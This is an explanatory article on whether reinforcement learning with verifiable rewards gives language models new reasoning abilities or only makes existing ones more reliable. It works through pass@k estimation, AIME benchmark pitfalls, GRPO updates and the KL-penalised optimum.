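# Can Reward Shaping Give a Language Model a Reasoning Ability It Lacks?

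## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train a neural network on a very large body of writing. Since 2024, many have added a stage for mathematics and programming, in which they give the model problems whose answers a computer can check and adjust it to produce correct answers more often. This stage is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour instead of from examples to copy. The added training greatly improves test results, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve problems that were beyond it or only makes it solve more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally.

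The answer affects where developers should put their effort. According to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), if reinforcement learning adds abilities, developers should work on better learning algorithms and exploration; if it only makes the model more consistent, the original model limits what it can achieve, and developers should work on its initial training and data. The same question applies to reward shaping, which means rewarding a model for partial progress as well as for success. These rewards may help a model learn to do something it could never do before, or they may only speed up its improvement at what it can already do.

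### A model as a set of probabilities

At each step, the network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "7 × 8 =", it might assign 0.95 to "56" and divide the rest among all other tokens. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Given a geometry problem, it has some probability of writing every possible solution, including nonsensical ones, and two draws will usually differ.

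An attempt is one complete text drawn from the model. On a reasoning problem, it normally consists of a chain of thought (the model's written working) and a final answer. The model's chance of success per attempt on a problem is the total probability of all the texts that end in the right answer. The dispute is about how training changes this chance on each problem.

The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning being studied. Often it has only been trained on raw text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from such models for mathematics, but for code and for problems with pictures they started from models already tuned to follow instructions. A claim that "the base model could not do this" therefore refers to a particular starting point.

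### Training on checked answers

The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published family of models, introduced a training stage under that name. The run was small, with about 10,000 prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

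*ReSyn* (2026) outlines the training loop. The training program picks a problem and has the model write several attempts at it, commonly eight. A checking program, the verifier, gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, so nobody has to read the attempts. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to make the rewarded attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and moves on to the next problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a computer can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution and run code against tests, but that an essay or an open-ended question offers no such check.

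The verifier normally checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. The model learns only from its own attempts and never sees a solution written by someone else. If all eight attempts fail, they all get a reward of 0, and the rewards provide no basis for favoring one over another in the update.

Reward shaping is one response to that last difficulty. Someone teaching a dog to fetch the newspaper could give it a biscuit only when it brings her the paper, but the dog may never do that by chance, and so never earn a biscuit. Instead, she rewards it in stages, first for walking to the door, then for picking up the paper, then for carrying it a few steps. Similarly, suppose a program must pass ten tests. Under the plain reward, a program that passes nine gets the same 0 as one that does not run at all. A shaped reward might give a tenth of a point for each test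 passed, so the first program would get 0.9 and the update could favor it over the second.

Added rewards need not measure progress on the problem itself. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded both correct answers and output in the required format. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, and in one variant they rewarded novelty by adding 0.1 when an attempt retrieved a set of paragraphs not yet seen in the current training batch. All these rewards change which attempts the training favours, but they don't supply any attempts that the model did not write. Anything a shaped reward adds must therefore come through texts the model can already produce at the time of scoring.

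### What "having" an ability can mean

Average accuracy does not show whether a model has learned anything new. Zhai and colleagues give the case of a model whose accuracy rises from 30% to 60%. On a set of ten problems, the model may have solved three every time before and now solve six every time, which means it has learned to solve three new problems. But the accuracy would rise by the same amount if the model had solved each problem on three tries out of ten and now solved each on six, and then it would have learned to solve no new problems.

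To separate them, researchers give the model k attempts at each problem and measure the share of problems it solves at least once, called pass@k. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. The problems the model solves at least once in k attempts are its solvable set, which much of the literature calls its "reasoning boundary".

"The model has the ability" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the correct answer has a probability above zero. This is useless as a test because almost any text passes it. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) explain that the softmax, the function a language model uses to turn its raw scores into probabilities, gives many token sequences a nonzero probability. Even a program that drew tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would pass the test, since it would write any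 given 500-token solution with a probability of one in 10 to the power 2,500. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random drawing would produce the correct reasoning given an astronomically large number of attempts.

Some formal definitions still rely on bare possibility. Zhai and colleagues define a model's boundary as the problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Read literally, this definition puts nearly every problem inside the boundary of nearly every model, so no training could widen it. In practice, they measured the problems solved within 64 attempts, which is more sensible.

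The second meaning is success within a stated number of attempts. Qu (2026) defends a version of it in *Primitives and Paths*, arguing that what matters is whether correct solutions turn up often enough to find within a feasible budget, because no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The number chosen is somewhat arbitrary, and the result also depends on the sampling settings, but anyone can check the claim once both are stated.

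The most demanding meaning is reliability, which is also close to ordinary usage. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), a philosophical analysis, defines a capability roughly as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". How reliable the model must be is a matter of taste. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) require an average of one success in eight attempts, a low threshold by most standards.

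The choice of meaning can settle the dispute before anyone runs an experiment. If having an ability only means that a correct solution is possible, reinforcement learning can't create one, because the model already has them all. If an ability requires reliability, reinforcement learning creates abilities routinely. Only success within a stated number of attempts leaves a question that experiments can answer, so it is the best basis for defining the two key terms. Training *redistributes* when it raises reliability without changing the solvable set. Training *creates* when the model comes to solve, by valid reasoning, problems that were outside that set. A single training run can do both, on different problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, as do Li and Liu with "elicitation"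 and "creation".

The words "by valid reasoning" exclude correct guesses. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each attempt, and about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts at the same problem.

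### Three problems

A base model might have a 0.3 chance of solving problem A on each attempt, a 0.003 chance for problem B and a 0.0000001 chance for problem C. If the chance per attempt is p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Wang and colleagues use this formula for a single problem.

| Problem | Chance per attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 256 attempts | Attempts needed for even odds |
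|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 94% | about 100% | 2 |
| B | 0.003 | 2.4% | 54% | 231 |
| C | 0.0000001 | 0.00008% | 0.003% | about 7 million |

Problem A is the easy case because nearly every group of eight attempts contains a success to reward. Training can raise the chance of success from 0.3 towards 1. The model becomes reliable at something it could already do, and pass@256 does not change.

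Training could also make B reliable without adding a new ability, though it would take longer. About one in 42 groups of eight attempts contains a success for the update to strengthen. Li and Liu would place B in the "tail" of the distribution, among behaviours that are rare on one attempt but appear under repeated sampling, and they warn that gains of this kind are especially easy to mistake for new abilities. As the table shows, the base model fails B every time in 46% of measurements with 256 attempts. B is then counted as outside the solvable set, so the trained model seems to have gained a new ability.

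Wang and colleagues note that no success in 128 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%. They nevertheless treat any rate below that as inability, so by their thresholds a rise on B from 0.003 to 0.9 would be a new capability. Li and Liu would call the same rise reweighting. Some of the disagreement in this literature is therefore about which success rates count as inability, and no experiment can settle that.

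C is different in practice. A group of eight attempts would contain a success about once in 1.25 million groups, so training that rewards only correct answers would almost never have a success to reinforce. Something else has to raise the chance of success first, such as practice on related problems, credit for useful steps, a hint, or a worked solution from a stronger model. If the model then solves C within 256 attempts and its reasoning is sound, the training has created an ability in the sense defined above.

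### The two positions

Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, meaning it moves probability onto answers the model already favours. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts and could already solve nearly every problem the trained models solved. The proposed explanation is that training can reward only what the model writes, which comes from the distribution it started with. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internals and reaches a similar conclusion, finding that training changed the final output distribution but did not reshape the internal representations of arithmetic errors. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods, and they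 name better exploration and many-step interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit.

The other camp holds that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, and that totals hide the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that a base model had failed in 256 attempts. Some became solvable under standard RLVR, but a larger number of once-solvable problems became unsolved, so the total showed no gain. Luck must account for part of this, since a problem like B can move from "unsolved" to "solved" on a second measurement with no training at all. Luck less easily explains another result from the same paper, in which training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Zhai and colleagues found that on 100 questions requiring two linked searches,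 their trained model gained five problems and lost one. That gain is small, given that the same model gained three and lost three on 100 mathematics problems, which the training had left out. As a mechanism, Wang and colleagues propose that making each step more reliable can make a long, practically hopeless chain of steps feasible.

Some recent work allows for both discovery and sharpening. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a run on a model with a trillion parameters, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while accuracy on one attempt kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* interprets this as discovery followed by sharpening, although it describes the discovered patterns as "dormant" since the first training, which could also fit the sharpening view. Qu argues that the question cannot be answered without knowing whether the base model ever produces complete solutions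 and, where it does not, whether it can at least carry out the separate steps.

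## How to tell a new ability from a more reliable old one: the AIME case

To tell whether training created an ability or only made an old one more reliable, researchers have to estimate success rates that may be far below 1% and check whether the successes are genuine. Many use AIME because its problems are hard, a computer can check the answers, and a new set comes out every year. But a year's set has only 30 problems, and each answer is a whole number below 1,000, so the results are easy to misread.

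### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@4 on a problem is to draw four attempts and see whether any of them is right. This gives a yes or a no, which may well change on a second try. Researchers therefore draw more attempts than they need and calculate the rest. Suppose that c of n attempts are correct. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, there are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the attempts, and C(n−c, k) of those picks contain only failures. The estimate is the share of picks with at least one success:

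pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model gets 2 of 8 attempts right, there are 70 ways to pick four attempts, and 15 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 78.6%. This method is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, as long as there are at least k attempts. Putting the observed success rate of 2/8 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 68.4%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

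Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. When n equals k, a problem scores 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so one lucky answer counts as much as 200 sound ones. When n is twice k, as when pass@1024 is estimated from 2,048 attempts, one correct attempt gives an estimate of 50%, two give about 75% and three about 87.5%.

### The AIME gap of a small model

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports AIME 2025 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, before and after several kinds of RLVR. These included GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem, and the paper's own reweighted training, which concentrates updates on problems the model rarely or never solves. Each model made 256 attempts at every problem.

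| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 | Problems solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% | 16 of 30 |
| After GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% | 14 of 30 |
| After reweighted training | 9.9% | 20.7% | 32.0% | 46.8% | 63.3% | 19 of 30 |

The base model's one-attempt score on AIME is 7.4%, which is 92.6 points short of full marks. It solved 16 of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. If training made it solve those 16 every time, its one-attempt score would rise to 53.3% without it solving any new problems. Redistribution could therefore close at most 45.9 points of the gap, because the other 46.7 points belong to problems the base model never solved.

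GRPO closed only 3.4 points, about 7% of the easier part of the gap, which redistribution could have closed. Its lead over the base model was gone by 16 attempts, and by 256 it trailed by 6.6 points, a pattern typical of sharpening. The lead of the reweighted training instead grew from 2.5 points at one attempt to 10 at 256, as one would expect if the model had learned to solve new problems.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured similar curves for other models, though only up to ten attempts. On AIME 2024, the RL-trained model DeepScaleR led the model it started from by 9.0 points at one attempt and by 0.2 points at ten. By contrast, the lead of a model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 grew from 5.7 points at one attempt to 13.5 at ten.

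The border between the two parts of the gap depends on the number of attempts. The base model's score rose by ten points between 128 and 256 attempts, and it would probably have kept rising with more. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many open base models solve nearly all of AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts.

A 7-billion-parameter model's score also doesn't show how well the best models perform. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 8.7% on AIME 2025, while a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 39.0%. Larger systems do much better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used two OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, to confirm the answers to competition problems that a range of small models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Researchers study the small models because they are open and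 cheap to train.

### What three problems prove

With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with reweighting solved three more problems than the base model. At best, it gained three problems and lost none, but three changes would all be gains one time in eight if gains and losses were equally likely. Five gains and two losses would be weaker evidence. The paper reports only one training run per method, so the variation between runs is unknown. The base model's count is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's scores imply that it solved 16 problems, while an appendix counts 15.

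Totals also don't show how few correct attempts some of the solved problems had. The base model's score fell by ten points, or about three problems, when the number of attempts halved from 256 to 128. Under the estimator above, a drop this large requires at least five of the 16 problems to have had three or fewer correct attempts.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* gives a useful test for such cases in its appendix. Suppose the base model fails a problem in all 256 attempts and the trained model solves it in c of 256. If training had changed nothing, each success would have been about equally likely to come from either model, so the chance that all c came from the trained model is roughly one half to the power c. For one success that chance is 50%, which is no evidence of a change. It falls to 3% for five successes and below 1% for seven.

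The paper applied the test to a standard RLVR run on three benchmarks. After two passes through the training problems, the model had solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed, but it had solved only three of them five or more times. The published counts imply that five of the 70 were AIME problems and that the model solved none of those five or more times. So no single AIME gain can be distinguished from luck. The losses are better established. By the end of training, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times.

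### Ways to score without a new ability

A model that guesses AIME answers uniformly at random has a 23% chance of hitting the correct answer at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. On a set of 30 problems, it would "solve" about seven with 256 attempts per problem and 19 with 1,024. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reports that Mathstral-7B, an open mathematics model from Mistral, scored 58.4% on AIME 2025 and 62.7% on AIME 2026 with 1,024 attempts per problem. Both scores are slightly below the 64% expected from random guessing.

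Mathstral's one-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 was 0.8%, eight times the rate of uniform guessing, and it solved some problems often and others never. A model's faulty reasoning tends to end in a plausible number, so the chance of a lucky hit can be higher than 1 in 1,000 on one problem and zero on another. But with this many attempts, the total number of problems answered correctly no longer separates solving from guessing. Guessing matters most on problems the model can barely solve, if at all, and those are where both sides of the dispute look for evidence.

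A model can also fail a problem only because of how it presents the answer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven ways that common checking programs reject correct work. Some read only the first boxed number and so miss a model's correction of its own mistake, and others require the word "Answer:" before the number. If training teaches the model the expected layout, problems it could already solve will look newly solved. The overtraining paper avoided some of these errors by accepting an attempt if any boxed expression in it was correct, and the base model's scores went up on every benchmark. But this rule also gives an attempt several guesses if it boxes several numbers.

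The wording of the prompt also affects the score. When Deng switched the untrained Mathstral from its own chat format to a plainer one, its pass@1024 rose from 58.4% to 64.2% on AIME 2025 but fell from 62.7% to 55.5% on AIME 2026. Shifts of six or seven points are as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to training.

Token limits cause a similar problem. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as a failure, however good its reasoning. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they lowered the limit and that attempts close to a limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. A model that learns to write more briefly can therefore score higher under a tight limit without reasoning any better. The tests in the AIME table above used a limit of 4,096 tokens, which is short by current standards but matches the limit Hochlehnert and colleagues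 set for models of this family.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, can distort the comparison in either direction. If the base model saw the problems, its many-attempt score will include remembered answers, and it will seem able to solve more problems by reasoning than it can. If the later training data or the tuning of the method favoured a particular test, the trained model will look better on that test than on others. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LIMR and Oat-Zero, scored 30.7% and 28.0% on AIME 2024, against 20.7% for the base model. On AIME 2025 they scored 7.8% and 8.8%, against 8.7%, so the gains of seven to ten points had vanished. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but they also call the 2025 test harder, and a hard test leaves a weak model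 less room to show a gain. DeepScaleR improved by about eight points on both tests, so gains from RL training don't always vanish on newer problems.

Finally, even one-attempt scores are noisy on 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, which determine which tokens the program draws. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how much the draws favour likely tokens, changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computer clusters changed one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. When they did this, most RL-trained versions of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no significant improvement over their starting point.

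### Counting only valid reasoning

If lucky answers inflate pass@k, one remedy is to check the working. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, but c counts only attempts with both a correct answer and a correct, complete chain of thought, so a problem scores zero if the model reaches the right answer only through bad logic.

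They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought several times, and they reported separate results for requiring at least one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found with other models. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended. The researchers also read samples themselves and found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

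The result is serious evidence against using plain pass@k to show that training adds nothing, but weaker evidence that training adds something, partly because it did not hold on every benchmark. On two easier benchmarks, the base model soon found valid solutions too, and on one that includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

The judge can also be wrong. If it accepts 5% of flawed solutions, a base model with 20 attempts that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning has a 64% chance of getting credit for the problem. That error would favour the base model, so it can't explain the gap. But a judge that wrongly rejects valid solutions because of the base model's untidy style would produce a gap like the one observed. Wen and colleagues checked some of the verdicts on the hardest problems by hand, and they call their reliance on a model judge a main limitation.

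We can't tell from a persistent gap in the average which problems changed, or how often the base model could already solve them. It may have been able to write valid solutions, but too rarely for one to turn up in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues' explanation fits that possibility at least as well as it fits the creation of new abilities. They argue that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so a reward for right answers favours sound reasoning on average. This can only happen if the model writes some sound solutions during training.

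Rewarding correct answers also does not remove bad reasoning quickly. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and tracked the questions that the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 steps, the model answered most of them correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

### Three AIME problems read line by line

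Deng provides the closest look at individual problems. The study trained Mathstral-7B with a variant of GRPO. To make the model explore more widely, each training prompt included a wrong solution to a different problem, written by a smaller model, and told Mathstral to write its own correct solution to the training problem. The test prompts did not include these wrong solutions. Pass@1024 rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on AIME 2025 and from 62.7% to 71.7% on AIME 2026. Both years' problems were released after the models' training data ended. Across the 60 problems, Deng counted 13 cases of "capability creation", in which the base model had no correct answer in 4,096 attempts and the trained model had at least one, and two cases of the reverse.

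The best of the 13 is problem 8 of AIME 2026, where the task is to count the divisors of 17017^17 that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The base model never answered it correctly, while the trained model did so 74 times in 4,096. One of the trained model's solutions, valid at every step, factors 17017 into 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, so every divisor is a product of powers of these primes with exponents from 0 to 17. It then splits the condition on the remainder modulo 12 into conditions modulo 3 and modulo 4. The exponents of 17 and 11 must add up to an odd number, and those of 7 and 11 to an even one. This leaves 18 × 9 × 9 × 18 = 26,244 divisors, and the answer is the last three digits, 244.

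The gain is real, but smaller than the 74 correct attempts suggest. Two language models judged only five of them to be rigorous. By the noise test above, a difference of five valid solutions to none would occur by luck about 3% of the time, and this was the most striking of 60 problems. But the gain is more credible because a model trained by the same algorithm without any drafts also solved the problem. It answered correctly 157 times, six of them with valid or nearly valid reasoning. So the training seems to have given Mathstral something it lacked, but the wrong drafts were not the cause.

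On problem 15 of AIME 2025, pass@1024 rose from 0% to 84.4%. That figure is based on six correct answers in 4,096 attempts, and uniform guessing would produce about four. The problem asks for the number of triples of whole numbers up to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. The published solution relies on the claim that every number leaves the same remainder as its cube when divided by 27, which is false for 2, whose cube is 8. After a long sum, the solution reaches 735, which happens to be correct.

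The base model had not shown an ability to solve Problem 22 of AIME 2026, so training did not take one away, even though the score fell from 87.5% to 0%. The 87.5% reflects three correct answers out of 2,048 in each of two batches, and all six depended on bad mathematics. In the published example, the model adds 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and gets 7/18 instead of 2/9.

Deng then had the two judges assess 239 attempts that reached the correct answer on problems where the trained model and the comparison models differed. Of these, 231 (97%) were judged to have flawed reasoning. The judges disagreed on 11 attempts, which Deng settled by rerunning one judge in an extended-thinking mode and by manual review. The 97% figure applies to the problems that decide whether the set of solvable problems has grown, not to correct AIME answers in general, because the sample left out the easier problems that every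 model solved. Only two of the 13 cases of "capability creation" included even one valid or nearly valid solution. Other models seemed to beat the trained one through 65 correct answers, but none of those answers had valid reasoning.

Most of the headline gain also depends on using the prompt from training. When Deng tested the trained model in Mathstral's own chat format, its pass@1024 was 60.9% on AIME 2025 and 65.7% on AIME 2026, only about three points above the base model in the same format. Of the 90 problems from three years of AIME, the trained model solved 78 at least once in 4,096 attempts and the base model solved 68, but random guessing with the same number of attempts would be expected to solve about 88.

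### Problems chosen because base models fail them

Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead build a test from problems that base models cannot solve. If the base model scores zero, any problem it solves after training should be one it could not solve before, and there are no losses to separate from the gains. They define a trained model's expansion rate as the share of these problems it solves within 1,024 attempts.

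They started with 53,682 competition-style problems from two public collections. They removed multiple-choice questions, problems that needed a picture and, to avoid disputes over format, problems without a whole-number answer, which left 34,515. They then discarded every problem that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. To filter out wrong answer keys, they kept only problems for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reproduced the recorded answer. They also removed problems that appeared in the standard tests, including AIME 2024 and 2025, which left 184.

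Eleven base models and about ten further-trained ones then each made 1,024 attempts at every problem. The full benchmark consists of the 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve, and its hardest part is the 41 that all eleven base models failed to solve. The benchmark also lists each model's failures separately, so researchers can test a trained model on exactly the problems that the model it was trained from could not solve.

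Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that the RL-trained models Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaleR-1.5B and Skywork-OR1 did not substantially expand what their base models could solve, even with 1,024 attempts. Newer models of the Qwen3 family did better, which the researchers tentatively attribute to training data closer to the benchmark. The RL-trained models' results count against the view that ordinary RLVR regularly creates abilities, but they don't show that it can't, since all of these models were small and most had been trained by similar recipes.

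The benchmark can also count a problem as unsolvable when the untrained model has a small chance of solving it. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,024, it can fail every attempt in the first round and still have a 63% chance of solving the problem in a second round of 1,024 attempts. A small positive expansion rate may therefore come from resampling alone. The selection tends to remove problems whose answers a base model easily guesses, but a trained model that guesses differently could still score, because the measure doesn't examine the reasoning.

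### A fairer test

A test for new abilities should set the same number of attempts and the same token limit for both models in advance. The token limit should be high enough that few attempts reach it. Each model should get the prompt that suits it best, and the checker should recognise a correct answer in any reasonable layout. For pass@1024, sampling at least 2,048 attempts per problem would be better than sampling 1,024, because with only 1,024 a single correct answer moves the estimate for that problem from 0 to 1.

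The results should list the number of correct attempts at each problem before and after training, including problems where the model got worse. The base model should also make a second set of attempts at the problems it failed. The number it then solves is the number of "new" abilities that appear without training, and only a gain clearly above that number needs explaining. Because results vary between reinforcement learning runs, the comparison should cover several of them.

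For every problem that seems to have changed status, someone has to read the attempts that reached the correct answer. Language models can do most of this reading if the solutions don't show which model wrote them, and if people check a sample of the verdicts, including the rejections. A problem should count as newly solved only when valid solutions recur, preferably in more than one training run.

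The problems should be newer than all the training data, and there should be more than 30 of them. Using several recent years of AIME would help, but older years are usable only with models whose training data ended before them. Problems with longer or less predictable answers would be harder to guess. Asking for a proof would nearly eliminate guessing, but proofs are much harder to check.

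## What training on correct answers does to a model

GRPO turns the rewards for a group of attempts into new probabilities by a rule simple enough to work through by hand.

### One GRPO update

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO then gives every attempt an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

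advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.58. The update pushes each attempt's probability up or down in proportion to its advantage. Rare successes get the strongest push, since a correct attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it is the only success among the eight but +0.38 if seven succeed.

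All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour as well.

Most versions also limit the size of the change. The objective in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Once this ratio passes 1 + ε, a positive advantage no longer raises the token's probability, which is known as clipping. If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping starts, while a token at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. An unlikely step therefore needs many rewarded attempts before it becomes likely.

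If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. On a problem with a success chance of 0.001, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%, so about 62 groups in 63 give no signal. Even if the model trained on this problem ten times, the chance of at least one success would be only 15%, unless training on other problems had raised the model's success chance in the meantime.

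Sampling also favours common methods over rare ones. Suppose that, on a given problem, the model uses one sound method with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.003. Both earn a reward of 1, but the model writes the first a hundred times as often, so the updates reinforce it far more. The rarer method can become less likely even though it is also sound.

### The best possible result under a penalty

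Many training programs subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from the base model. With such a penalty, it is possible to calculate what perfect training would produce. For a single problem x, let π_base(y) be the base model's probability of writing text y, π(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_base(y)]

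The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

To find the maximum, define a candidate distribution

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_base(y)] + β log Z. When we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, π_base cancels out, leaving

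J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The remaining sum is the divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π* is the best possible result. Up to a constant factor, π*(y|x) equals π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The formula multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, it multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). The probabilities of two correct solutions keep the same ratio, and a text whose probability is exactly zero stays at zero. In this sense, training only reweights answers that the base model can already write.

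But reweighting can be very powerful. If β is 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 22,000. Applied to the three example problems from the background section, this gives:

| Problem | Base model's chance per attempt | Chance per attempt at the optimum | At least one success in 256 attempts at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 99.99% | about 100% |
| B | 0.003 | 98.5% | about 100% |
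| C | 0.0000001 | 0.22% | 43% |

The model would go from having almost no chance of solving Problem C to solving it within 256 attempts nearly half the time. With β at 0.05, it would solve C on 98% of attempts. So the formula does not show that RLVR is limited to what the base model can solve in practice. The limit comes from search, because the model must write a correct solution to C before training can multiply the probability of such solutions.

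In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) draw another conclusion from the same mathematics. The optimum never lowers the chance of success on any problem, so it can't lower pass@k for any k. When a trained model's pass@k does fall, the cause must be something the formula leaves out.

### The support argument

A model's support is the set of texts to which it gives nonzero probability. *The Invisible Leash?* argues that RLVR keeps a model close to the support of its base model, because training can only reward solutions that the model samples. Strictly speaking, nearly every text is in the support, so Wu and colleagues use "empirical support", their term for the solvable set.

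The comparisons below test RL-trained models against the models they were trained from, problem by problem. The tests covered mathematics, code, science, logic and factual questions, and most used 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per problem. The tests of OLMo-2-1B covered only mathematics and used 256 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
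| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the consistent excess of losses is hard to dismiss as luck. But every model except OLMo-2-1B could still solve at least 93% of the problems it could solve before training.

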